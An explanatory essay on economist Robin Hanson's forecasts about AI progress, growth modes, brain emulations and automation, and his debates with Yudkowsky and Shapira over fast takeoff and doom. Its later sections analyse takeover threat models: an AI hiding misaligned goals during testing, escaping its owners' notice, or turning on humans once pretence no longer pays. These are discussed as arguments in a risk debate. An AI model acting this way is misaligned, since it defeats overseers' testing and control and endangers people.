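# Robin Hanson on AI progress and AI risk since ChatGPT

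## What Hanson believed before ChatGPT

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that no single project will cause an explosion in the power of artificial intelligence (AI). He does expect machines to take over most human work eventually, and he thinks the world economy may then grow extremely fast. He disagrees with people who think this could happen within weeks, inside one computer system, and who want to prepare now for that system escaping control. He had laid out most of his case before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. What LLMs have done since then is relevant to nearly everything he had forecast.

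Hanson once believed an AI forecast that failed. In the early 1980s, as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, he came across articles by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, a program that looked for new rules of thumb and tried to improve the ones it had. He also believed newspapers that promised AI would soon transform the economy, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and in 1984 he left for Silicon Valley with master's degrees in physics and philosophy. He spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, and also earned a doctorate in social science. He now says that bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every thirty years since the 1910s.

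### The quarrel with Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued there at length about a scenario now known as foom, in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it goes from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The argument was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, he argued, but an AI that could rewrite its own code would use each improvement to get better at improving itself. Hanson thought that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so that many systems improve together and none gets far ahead. He gave less than a 1% chance to a single hand-coded AI jumping without warning from nearly powerless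 to overwhelmingly powerful, and understood Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%.

Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start on self-improving tools could let a small group pull far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team looked like a good candidate. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Yudkowsky replied that the self-improvement loop had been too weak, because better tools did not improve the toolmakers' brains. That is a fair reply, but it means the two men were disagreeing about a kind of system that nobody had yet built.

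After a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that their disagreement came down to the size of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking, meaning how a mind fits together rather than what it knows. As evidence that these insights were big, Yudkowsky pointed to humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees, their close relatives. Hanson replied that humans won by accumulating know-how through culture, which helps a species little until it has enough of it and then helps enormously, so the brain need not have been greatly redesigned. He also brought up Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired for its architecture. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from working on it that the main obstacle was content, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. Hanson therefore expected future superintelligences to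 get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition.

### Growth modes

Hanson's reason for expecting enormous change anyway comes from economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. The history looks, on his account, like a few long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He calls these periods growth modes. In the model he preferred, which allows one mode to give way to the next either abruptly or gradually, the figures come out like this:

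| Growth mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before | Next doubling time, if the next jump is the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 | 2.3 weeks |

The jump in the hunting row compares hunting's growth with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years before humans appeared. The last column is industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, about 2,300 days, divided by each past jump. Dividing by 144, the unrounded jump for industry, gives 16 days, or 2.3 weeks.

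The real economy doubles about every 15 years, not every 6.3, because in this model the change from farming to industry is still under way. If we start from the observed 15 years (about 5,475 days) instead, a mode 100 times faster doubles in about 55 days. The economy would then grow roughly a hundredfold a year, compared with a little under 5% now. In his later post "AI Risk, Again", which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson still had the economy doubling every few months or faster after the next transition.

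Three jumps are a thin basis for a forecast, and one of them starts from brain size rather than output. Hanson tested the method by fitting his models only to data up to 1900. A plain sum of growth curves then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the following century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the models predict growth rates more reliably than dates. Some of his methods for dating the next transition gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he revised the paper, while others gave years between 2067 and 2120. He still thought a dramatic change was likely within a century.

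A faster growth mode can have more than one owner. In the 2008 debate, Hanson noted that the origin of life seems to have wiped out every rival form, whereas farming and industry left far smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaking more easily, which lets others copy the leaders. So he could expect an economy that doubles in weeks and still put the probability of foom below 1%.

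### Brain emulations

Hanson's best-known candidate for the next mode is the brain emulation, or em, which is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Making one would take a fine-grained scan, good models of brain cells and a great deal of computing power, but no theory of how intelligence works. He has compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines, of which perhaps 100 run most of the time and the rest handle particular situations that come up occasionally. Evolution took a very long time to find those lines, so if he is right, copying the whole program looks easier than writing a new one.

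In 2008 he accepted the view of most veteran AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades from success. Trend projections suggested that brain emulations (ems) would take two to six decades, so he guessed that they would come first. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society ems might form, and he has estimated that their economy would double every month or faster. Some of his forecasts seem to conflict because only some of them count ems. His 2008 forecast that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century included them. The much longer estimates he gave in later interviews are for AI built without copying a brain.

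### The 2019 interview

The fullest statement of those longer estimates is AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that studies AI forecasting. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He knew that AI researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years, but he didn't trust their answer. He recalled a survey in which researchers put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far away as the date when computers could do almost everything. If computers can do everything more cheaply, the two dates should nearly coincide. He preferred to ask people with 20 years in one specialty how far it had come in that time. If the distance left is five times the distance covered, the rest will take a century at the same rate. He later told the Future of Life Institute that he got several centuries when he tried this himself.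 He granted that past experience would stop being a guide if the tools, people or incentives changed much.

Even if the average wait for AI is long, it could still arrive early. Hanson thought the chance of this depended on what he calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few big steps. If AI can only arrive in one leap, after an average wait of 200 years, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify starting work now. But if progress consists of many small steps and the field is only halfway, the chance of covering the rest in five years is far lower. He thought the evidence favoured small steps. Locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. (Citations are an odd measure here, since they count how often researchers mention an idea, not how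 much it improves a machine.) AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, was a lump, but in his view no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. He said that a better architecture that made a system 10 or 100 times better would shift his view, but he expected an improvement of more like 10%.

Hanson's expectation of slow, smooth progress was also his main reason for saying that work on AI safety should wait. He argued that people would know more later, and that money saved now would buy more work then. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers do plan for accidents that never happen, he said, but they work from the design of a particular plant. He would still have kept somewhere between a dozen and a hundred people on the subject, partly so that someone would notice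 when it was time to do more. He was more bothered by how much of their attention people who think about the future gave to AI risk. He also feared that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, offered Hanson an argument for early safety work that does not depend on foom. If human-level AI might arrive within about 20 years and resemble the neural networks of the day, then safety research on those networks could already be useful. Hanson had no objection to such research on that assumption, but he thought the assumption unlikely. His advice to wait therefore depends heavily on his timeline, and Bergal (2019) thought after the interview that the timeline explained a lot of his disagreement with the AI risk community.

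### The last year before ChatGPT

By 2022 new AI systems were impressing people enough that some urged Hanson to change his mind. He replied in May with *Foom Update*, on Overcoming Bias. He granted that fairly simple designs, with enormous numbers of parameters (the values a system adjusts as it learns) and very large datasets, now did well on a wide range of tasks. But he saw little sign of foom. The systems did almost nothing to improve themselves, their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, and the best of them was not much better than the second or third best. He thought advanced AI was still "a long way off". He did concede, somewhat at odds with what he had written in 2011, that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence on the new systems' performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI.

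In June he followed with *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, also on Overcoming Bias, which sets out what to expect if AI develops the way energy or transport did. Many suppliers would sell similar systems at similar prices, abilities would rise gradually, and people would fix most problems as they appeared. At the time, AI made up less than 5% of the economy. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army and stopped answering to its owners could do more damage, but Hanson treated this as a coup, a danger that societies already know how to limit. He thought liability insurance would be enough for cars and planes. His argument depends throughout on competition, with smart AIs facing other AIs and humans having AI advisers. He ended by asking critics what he was missing, and why early work on control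 is worth so much if AI progress is not unusually lumpy.

The Future of Life Institute released its interview with him on 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT came out. He placed the AI boom past its peak. Asked how anyone would know that this boom was different, he offered several measures:

- **Share of income.** Most of the world's income still pays for human labour. He wanted to see when the share going to computers and software would match it, and at past rates that was a long way off.
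- **Prices of technology firms.** Investors who foresaw a breakthrough would bid these up. The rise over the previous ten years had been less dramatic than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.
- **Automation of jobs.** He had studied about 900 kinds of American job from 1999 to 2019. The features that predicted automation had not changed, and jobs that became more automated showed no related change in wages or numbers of workers.
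- **Revenue from customers.** He thought this the most direct test of the newest systems. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would bring in less than $1 billion over roughly ten years. A forecasting site put the odds at about even.

Of these measures, only share prices reflect expectations about the future. Income shares, job data and revenue respond after employers and customers adopt a technology, so AI could advance a long way in the laboratory before any of them changed. Hanson would not call this lag a fault, because he thought the time to worry was when systems misbehaved in uses where a lot was at stake, such as banking, and not in video games.

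His expectations on record at the end of November 2022 were these:

- AI that earns as much as human workers is probably several centuries away, unless something breaks the trend.
- Ems will probably arrive before other human-level AI (his guess in 2008; in 2022 he thought the new systems said little about it either way).
- The world economy will probably enter a much faster growth mode within a century, with a doubling time of weeks or months.
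- The chance of foom is under 1% (2008), and recent systems have not raised it.
- Knowledge and computing power will matter much more than new architecture, and rival systems will stay close in ability.
- Products like GPT-3 will earn less than $1 billion in about ten years.
- Most safety work should wait for concrete systems that do concrete harm.

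## What Hanson says language models confirm and change

By March 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Hanson's Twitter feed was full of people saying that companies had been irresponsible to make and release such models. Hanson replied in *ai risk again* that the world economy would probably enter a much faster growth mode "in the next few centuries", most likely because of AI. In the growth paper he revised in 2000, he had thought such a change likely within one century, so his estimate after ChatGPT was, if anything, later.

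Since then, Hanson has said that LLMs mostly fit his expectations but surprised him in one respect, and that they do not yet provide a test of foom.

### What changed

The surprise Hanson describes most openly is that LLMs gave writers like him an audience they hadn't known about. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said these writers had argued carefully in public for some twenty years without much prestige, and LLMs had learned from their work. He thinks the models give more weight to an argument's logic, and less to its author's standing, than human readers do, though he suspects this may not last. He also hopes LLMs will find and resolve contradictions between academic fields. When he points out a conflict to a model, it agrees that the conflict exists and can work with a proposed resolution, but this doesn't change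 the answers other people get.

His revenue estimates changed much more. Before ChatGPT, he had bet that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion over roughly ten years. In *When AI Day of Reckoning?* (April 2026), he estimated that AI across all industries would grow over the next decade to earn about $1 trillion a year. The second figure covers every kind of AI, so the two aren't directly comparable. But if GPT-3's successors earned only 1% of it, they would still bring in $10 billion in a single year, ten times what he had bet such products wouldn't reach in roughly ten years. He doesn't mention the bet in the post or say that he had underestimated the demand for LLMs.

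He has not retracted his long timelines in any of these posts and interviews either. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away. In 2026 he was less definite, telling Info-Tech Research Group that people might find a way to make current AI much more widely useful, but that he bet they would not. He said another boom in about thirty years might then produce machines that replace human workers completely. That is much sooner than a century, but he offered it as a possibility, not a forecast. He also still saw a substantial chance that ems would be the first human-level AI.

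### What he thinks fits the pattern

Hanson bets against this boom mainly because the earlier ones, which came about every thirty years, all faded. In 2023 he traced alarms about automation back to at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear that machines would soon take over all human labour, and they were wrong. When his interviewer asked in 2026 whether this time might be different, he answered that every time is different, so pointing to new features of the latest technology doesn't help much.

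Three or four false alarms are a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After three false alarms it gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of being real, and after four a 1 in 6 chance. Those odds justify betting against the present boom but not ignoring it. Hanson seems to agree. He told Info-Tech Research Group that any burst could be the last, which is one reason he wants insurance against mass job loss in place early.

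The AI business also looks ordinary to him. In 2022 he expected many suppliers to sell similar systems at similar prices. In 2026 he pointed to Chinese open-weight models, which threatened to undercut the leading American companies. He expected prices to fall until they barely covered the cost of serving one more customer, and he expected investors in Anthropic and OpenAI to lose their money. This is compatible with his trillion-dollar estimate, because an industry can have high revenue and very little profit.

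Even a big success for AI would fit Hanson's expectations. In the interview, his baseline was that spending on software would triple in something like ten years and that 20% of it would go to AI companies, providing about half of their revenue. He expected the economic effect to be about as large as the internet's, or a bit larger. But the world economy has doubled about every 20 years for more than a century, and he thinks each doubling needed innovations of roughly this size. An AI boom as big as the internet would therefore just keep growth at its usual rate. His position is hard to refute from economic data, since anything short of a visible jump in growth counts as normal.

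### What he thinks LLMs leave open

Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group, as a concession to Yudkowsky's side, that it is still too early to see whether foom will happen. He remains sceptical of it, as he was in 2008.

He had been more dismissive in a March 2023 post, where he called the new chatbots "especially unlike" the systems that worried people, which improve themselves, can do almost everything and pursue hidden plans. That contrast is now partly out of date, because by 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to models that read the project's files, write code, run tests and try again. But a note Hanson added to the post also applies to these agents. Some people expected that models trained to predict the next piece of text would, with enough data and hardware, match humans at many kinds of behaviour. Hanson argued that this would not be enough for foom, because a system would also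 need to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures.

We can also learn little about ems from LLMs, or about LLMs from ems. Hanson could forecast ems in detail because they would inherit the known limits and inclinations of human brains, whereas an LLM only learns from text that people have written. He said in 2026 that LLMs could still turn into a vast range of things. His doubts that they will soon replace most workers rest mainly on the history of automation, not on a theory of what LLMs can do.

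### Why he expects slow automation

His best evidence is the study of American jobs that he had brought up in 2022, which he did with Keller Scholl, then a graduate student in policy analysis. They were testing a claim that was in the news. Hanson recalled in *Automation* that in October 2019 a moderator had told the Democratic presidential candidates that about a quarter of American jobs could disappear to automation within ten years. If a new kind of technology were driving a revolution, the speed at which jobs become automated and the kinds of jobs affected should already be changing.

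In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They compared these reports with 251 other features of the jobs from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They also tested pay, the number of workers, and two measures other researchers had built to show which jobs were vulnerable as predictors of automation. These last four predictors accounted for only about 15% of the variation between jobs.

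Mundane job features predicted automation much better than the two vulnerability measures did. Hanson reported in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that the best 25 features explained more than half the variation, and that the vulnerability measures no longer helped once he and Scholl included these features. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Besides the stable predictors, pay and employment he had cited in 2022, the study found no net change in the overall level of automation, though Hanson warned that language habits might hide one. If people come to expect more from machines, a job they call "highly automated" in 2019 may involve more automation than one they called that in 1999. In May 2025 he added that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference.

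The study is good evidence against the claims people were making in the 2010s but much weaker evidence about LLMs. The extra five years can include only the first couple of years after ChatGPT, and they end before coding agents were in wide use. An average over 832 job types would also barely change if AI transformed a few of them, such as programming. Hanson allowed for effects in narrow categories like jobs that use robots.

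The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, lists two more of his reasons among the topics of its 2024 interview with him. One is that chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy. The other is that automation grows steadily even though computing power grows exponentially.

A simple model shows how automation can advance steadily while computing power grows exponentially. Suppose the amounts of computing power that machines need for different tasks are spread evenly over twenty factors of ten. Each tenfold gain in computing power then automates another 5% of tasks. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, automation rises by one percentage point a year and takes a century to finish. In such a world, a machine that beats the chess champion can do few other tasks.

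The result depends on tasks being evenly spread. If a third of all tasks are close together, one more factor of ten, or one new method, could reach all of them within a few years. LLMs are the best candidate so far for such a method, since the same model can write, translate, program and do mathematics. Data from 1999 to 2019 can't settle whether tasks cluster this way, because no such method existed then.

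The interview also covers software rot, the tendency of large software systems to become harder to change as people modify them, until starting again is cheaper than another repair. If AI systems rot too, a society has to keep paying to rebuild them, and a shrinking economy might become unable to afford it. But AI companies already train new models from scratch fairly often, and models that write code cheaply also make old systems cheaper to replace. Rot seems a better argument about AI in a declining civilization, which Hanson expects, than about AI in the next ten years.

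### The innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argued that falling fertility will cause world population to peak in perhaps thirty years and then shrink. He expects innovation to fall in proportion to the economy and "grind to a halt". It would resume only well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later. If the economy keeps doubling every 20 years until the peak, it would double one and a half more times, to a little under three times its present size.

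Cheap human-level AI would prevent the innovation pause, because machines could replace the missing people, but it would have to arrive before the economy had shrunk too far. The figure of 60 to 90 years in the 2024 interview probably refers to this deadline. The Cognitive Revolution lists "achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" directly after an innovation pause of several centuries, and later lists a topic about reaching human-level AI in the next thousand years. If population peaks in thirty years and the decline takes a few more decades to have serious effects, then 60 to 90 years is roughly the time left to develop human-level AI. On this reading, the figure doesn't indicate how likely people are to meet the deadline. This reading would also explain how Hanson can put human-level AI centuries away without thinking that the remaining work would take centuries at today's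 pace.

In *This Too Shall Pass*, Hanson supports his expectation of decline with the history of ten past civilizations, including Rome, Han China, the Maya and the Inca. The median one declined by more than 80% from peak to trough, over about two and a half centuries. World output looks far safer, since its biggest documented setback was the Black Death, which killed about 16% of the world's people. Hanson explains both records with a model in which civilizations arise at random, grow and then decline, with later ones reaching higher peaks. The world total keeps growing as long as several civilizations exist and fall at different times. Trade, travel and talk have now joined most of the world into one civilization, so he expects the whole world to fall together in the next few centuries. An 80% drop in population would leave about 1.6 billion people.

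Ten cases is a small sample, and most of them are famous partly because they collapsed, which makes a large median decline less surprising. Hanson responds to the small sample by saying that human groups of every size, from tiny bands to empires, show patterns of rise and fall. One of his readers objected that past civilizations lost ground to rivals, which a single world civilization doesn't have. Hanson concedes that invasion by outsiders applies much less today, but he thinks all the other common explanations for past collapses could still apply.

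Hanson now worries more about the pause than about AI. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the world of ems might come later than he had hoped, because today's civilization could decline first and insular, fertile groups such as the Amish could replace it. Only one of the twelve posts he published on Overcoming Bias between 18 September and 26 October has AI in its title, and most are about culture and morality (Hanson, 2026). But his forecast of a pause depends on his AI timeline, because the pause never happens if human-level AI arrives by the 2050s and people allow it to multiply.

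### The evidence of late 2026

Hanson gave the clearest test of his own views in April 2026. Programming seems the most promising use of AI, and the world spends about $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year on software. Companies have many projects they want to do but can't afford, so he reasoned that if AI halves the total cost of software, spending on it should more than double.

This assumes that demand is very sensitive to price. Suppose the quantity of software people buy varies with its price P as P<sup>−e</sup>, where e is the elasticity of demand. Spending is price times quantity, so it varies as P<sup>1−e</sup>, and halving the price multiplies spending by 2<sup>e−1</sup>. Spending rises only if e is more than 1, and more than doubles only if e is more than 2, meaning people buy more than four times as much software at half the price. If e were 1.5, spending would rise by about 40%. A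 modest rise could therefore mean that AI had not cut costs much, as Hanson would conclude, or that costs had fallen but demand was less elastic than he thought.

He also stressed that writing code is only part of the cost of software. Somebody has to spot the opportunity, find the money, define what the software should do, test it and support its users. Projects take six to nine months, and organisations need one to three years to change how they work. He concluded that once there is wide agreement that AI makes software much cheaper, the software industry should grow substantially within about three years. If it doesn't, he expects a crash. A few days later, after talking with the programmer Bram Cohen, he added the estimate behind his trillion-dollar figure, which is that software spending is about as likely as not to grow two- to threefold in a decade.

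The date of the test depends on when the consensus formed. A reader objected that AI's coding ability had changed dramatically in the previous three months, and that a year earlier many software engineers could reasonably doubt that it would change their work soon. If the consensus formed around the end of 2025, the test falls around the end of 2028.

Meanwhile, AI's abilities have kept growing quickly. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems had proved famous conjectures in mathematics.

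This is fairly easy to reconcile with Hanson's economic forecast. He had told Info-Tech Research Group that current AI would do well wherever people work with precise, well-defined rules, and that mathematics is much like software in this respect. But he added that mathematics is such a small industry that it "hardly matters compared to software".

Hanson based his timelines on the assumption that a field would keep progressing at the same speed as in its last twenty years. Someone using this method for machine mathematics in 2019 would probably not have expected AI to prove famous conjectures within seven years. Hanson had granted that the method would fail if the tools changed much. In mathematics they clearly have, and if the same happens in other fields, his estimate of a century or more loses its main basis.

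The job figures fit Hanson's views better. He expects AI to take over parts of most people's work without threatening their jobs. Employment in the American industries most exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but any effect on the economy as a whole is still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Far fewer than a quarter of American jobs have disappeared in the seven years since the debate that prompted Hanson's study.

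Other economists also expect most jobs to change slowly. Charles Jones of Stanford said in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the vast majority of jobs have parts that are difficult or impossible to automate, with software engineering as the exception. The economists surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave an average probability of 14% to a 2030 scenario in which AI outperforms all software engineers, matches highly competent chief executives and runs robots that can do every task in a factory. Hanson's bet that this boom won't produce machines that do everything is therefore not unusual among economists. But a 14% chance of something close to such machines within a few years would be hard to reconcile with a wait of a century or more.

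## Why Hanson still rejects fast takeoff and doom

Hanson thinks AI won't wipe out humanity, and only partly because he expects human-level AI to be far off. Even if it arrived much sooner, he would expect the transition to take years rather than days, with many firms taking part and testing their systems along the way. He made this case in "AI Risk, Again", a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias.

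Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and largely agrees with Yudkowsky, answered the post in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He debated Hanson for two hours in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (2024), where he put his own probability of doom at about 50% and Hanson's at under 1%.

### A decade of warning

Hanson starts from growth modes. If past trends continue, the move to the next mode will take roughly a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for the standard testing of big computer systems to reveal misalignment.

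Hanson has a reason besides past trends to expect the economy to double every few months after that. He says a fully automated factory already takes only a few months to produce as much value as it cost to build, so factories that build factories could double about that fast.

When a reader objected that self-improving AI is unlike past innovations, Hanson answered in the comments on Overcoming Bias that all earlier growth also "came from recursive self-improvement of the world economy". The reader called this a fair point, but added that industry grew in many places at once because it spread no faster than people could pass on knowledge. Rivals can keep up if AI takes months to double its abilities, but probably not if it takes minutes or hours. The factory figure doesn't settle which will happen, because it is a limit on how fast an economy can add machines, and a better algorithm can run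 on existing ones.

Shapira asked what rule of inference allows anyone to apply the growth trend to AI at all. If somebody were about to drop a 100-megaton bomb on New York, he argued, we would work out the physics and the economic damage to judge whether humanity would die out, without objecting that the explosion was too quick to fit the history of economic transitions. In his view, people can only tell whether a trend is relevant after reasoning about causes.

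Hanson replied that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating rates of change and was only appealing to uncertainty. Shapira did have a causal argument, which is that some possible AI designs could plan their way to almost any outcome, and he thinks these designs are fairly simple, so the path to the first one may be short. But that argument doesn't provide a rate of change either. Hanson at least has an estimate, though it comes from very few transitions.

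His own forecast is also a problem for the argument about testing. He says a further transition, to an even faster growth mode, might plausibly follow within a year or two. A transition that takes a decade lasts about two thirds of the economy's present doubling time of 15 years. If the later transition also took two thirds of a doubling time, and the economy were by then doubling every three months, it would last two months. Testers would have much better tools, but human owners would think no faster than they do today.

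When Shapira asked in the 2024 debate what would count as a warning, Hanson said he would watch for machines taking over job tasks faster and for rising revenue at the companies that supply them. Shapira compared humans to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which had a few decades to respond to human growth but could adapt only by evolving over hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson answered that other species had very little ability to monitor threats or coordinate against them. People have that ability, but both of his warning signs lag behind the technology, as do most of the measures he offered in 2022.

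### Firms as superintelligences

Hanson also doubts that humans need perfect control over AI. Leaders of organisations already extract what economists call rents, using their positions to gain at the expense of owners, customers and suppliers. Competition keeps these rents tolerable, even though large firms are in effect superintelligent compared with any one person. AIs might be harder to control than human managers because they would be faster, more competent and culturally more distant, but he thinks people could live well even if rents doubled or quadrupled. Some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each venture would be a small part of the world.

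Shapira granted that firms are somewhat superintelligent, but he expects AIs to be far more so. He imagines something smarter than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human. A firm also depends on employees who can refuse an order or warn the police, but an AI made of copies of itself might not.

Hanson answers that economists who study agency (how owners control the people who act for them) have not found that smarter agents take larger rents. He discussed this problem with the political commentator Richard Hanania in CSPI's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, and returned to it in April 2023 in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, his longest reply to the doom arguments that spring. This is weak evidence, because the research is about humans, and the differences in ability between humans are tiny compared with the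 gap Shapira has in mind.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson also observes that most working adults could gang up on retirees and take their property, but don't. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not out of kindness. Whoever starts such a grab also makes the next one easier, and might be its victim. So humans needn't rely on AIs being kind, provided that AIs have similar reasons to obey the law. Such reasons could restrain AIs that fear one another, but not a single AI with no equals, so the argument depends heavily on whether foom can happen.

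### Seven conditions for foom

In "AI Risk, Again", Hanson lists what would have to happen for foom to end in human extinction. His conditions come to roughly these seven:

1. One small venture finds a single, extremely potent innovation.
2. It keeps rivals from using the innovation while its system grows.
3. The system becomes far more able than anyone else in nearly every important field.
4. It manages the huge coordination problems inside itself.
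5. It acts as an agent with its own plans and goals, and not as a tool.
6. Its goals end up radically different from the ones its owners tested for.
7. Its owners don't notice in time to stop it.

Hanson accepts that a fast takeoff is logically possible but thinks it very far from anything in past experience. Farming and industry may each have begun with one underlying innovation, but large parts of the world then grew together. In the Quillette essay, he argued that three things are rare: very big technical leaps, technologies that improve nearly every ability, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project. A technology with all three features should therefore be rarer still.

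The probability that all seven conditions hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If, for illustration, the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all seven would be 0.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8%. At 70% each, it would be about 8%.

Independence matters even more than the individual numbers. Suppose a shared cause, such as a method that greatly raises general intelligence, makes all seven conditions likely at once. In every row of this table each condition still has a 50% chance when taken alone, and the numbers are again only illustrative:

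| How the conditions are related | Chance that all seven hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Shared cause has a 10% chance; each condition is 90% likely with it and about 46% without it | 5% |
| Shared cause has a 50% chance; each condition is 90% likely with it and 10% without it | 24% |
| All seven always occur together | 50% |

Shapira made this objection in the debate. He said anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, and that he could do the same to safety by listing conditions such as laboratories having excellent security and regulators pausing AI at the right moments. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to name the underlying event that makes the conditions occur together. That demand is reasonable, and Shapira's answer is superintelligence.

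### Does superintelligence explain the rest?

Shapira thinks a superintelligent AI could build its own highly productive economy, whatever its rivals were doing. He thinks its powers would far exceed the difficulty of coordinating itself. If it weren't obviously an agent, he thinks it would contain a part that was, so a small modification would make the whole system one.

Hanson called this circular. He wrote that an AI far ahead of all others exists only after foom, so Shapira can't use its superintelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. This objection is convincing on secrecy and monitoring, because both must fail while the system is still fairly weak, but less so on coordination and agency. A system needs to coordinate an enormous operation only after it has become enormous, and by then it might well be able to.

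Companies have also made the agency condition easier to meet since 2023 by selling AI agents that carry out long tasks. But these agents still mostly pursue goals that users give them, whereas Hanson's condition requires a system with plans and goals of its own.

Hanson describes the dangerous system's goals as "nearly maximally non-aligned", or orthogonal to its owners' wishes in a space of many dimensions. Two directions picked at random in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular, so goals that drifted at random would have almost nothing in common with the original ones. Critics reply that an AI could have the wrong goals from the start, without any drift, and behave well during tests because it expected people to correct it otherwise. One reader of the post told Hanson that he must think either such deception is unlikely or testers can catch it fairly easily. Hanson seems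 to lean towards the second view. He wrote in Quillette that humans also deceive when they can get away with it, which is why people test for deception in unusual situations and watch more closely when circumstances change quickly.

Another critic, commenting on Shapira's essay, argued that owners could miss the danger even if no superintelligence was deceiving them. The critic said developers had no good way to measure the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and no mechanism to stop a training run automatically. If a company did stop a run, its managers would be tempted to resume it before a rival caught up. Hanson replied that businesses track revenue in great detail and would investigate if unhappy customers were leaving. The critic answered that an AI planning a takeover wouldn't drive customers away first.

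Ordinary software gives the critics some support. A reader pointed to Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet used, which went undiscovered for about two years. Log4Shell, another serious flaw, went undiscovered for about seven. Customers had no reason to complain about either flaw until somebody found it. Neither case involved software that was seeking power, but both show that normal commercial testing can miss something dangerous for years.

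The underlying disagreement is about whether intelligence is one thing that can increase rapidly inside a single mind. Shapira thinks it is, and calls it optimisation power, the ability to find actions that achieve a goal. When Shapira described it in the debate, Hanson asked why it wasn't just a summary of all our capacities. Hanson still credited human success mainly to culture, as he had in 2011, and added that spreading innovations usually mattered more than inventing them.

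After the debate, Shapira used this point against Hanson. A discovery could spread within one giant AI in under a millisecond. If spreading is the slow part of innovation, removing that delay should make innovation much faster. This seems a good argument even if Hanson is right about culture. How local the speedup would be depends on how quickly discoveries leak to rival firms.

### Doom without foom

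Even a sound argument against foom wouldn't rule out every route to doom. A reader of "AI Risk, Again" described one in which no system improves suddenly, but many firms hand power to AIs that only appear to share their goals. When people discover the problem, the AIs no longer gain anything by pretending, and they turn on humans and perhaps on each other. Hanson's seven conditions don't cover this case, so he has to rely on testing, law and competition between AIs.

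Shapira likewise said that his argument doesn't depend on AI surpassing humanity in a weekend. It would still hold if that took years or even decades, as long as people couldn't align the AIs or catch up with them.

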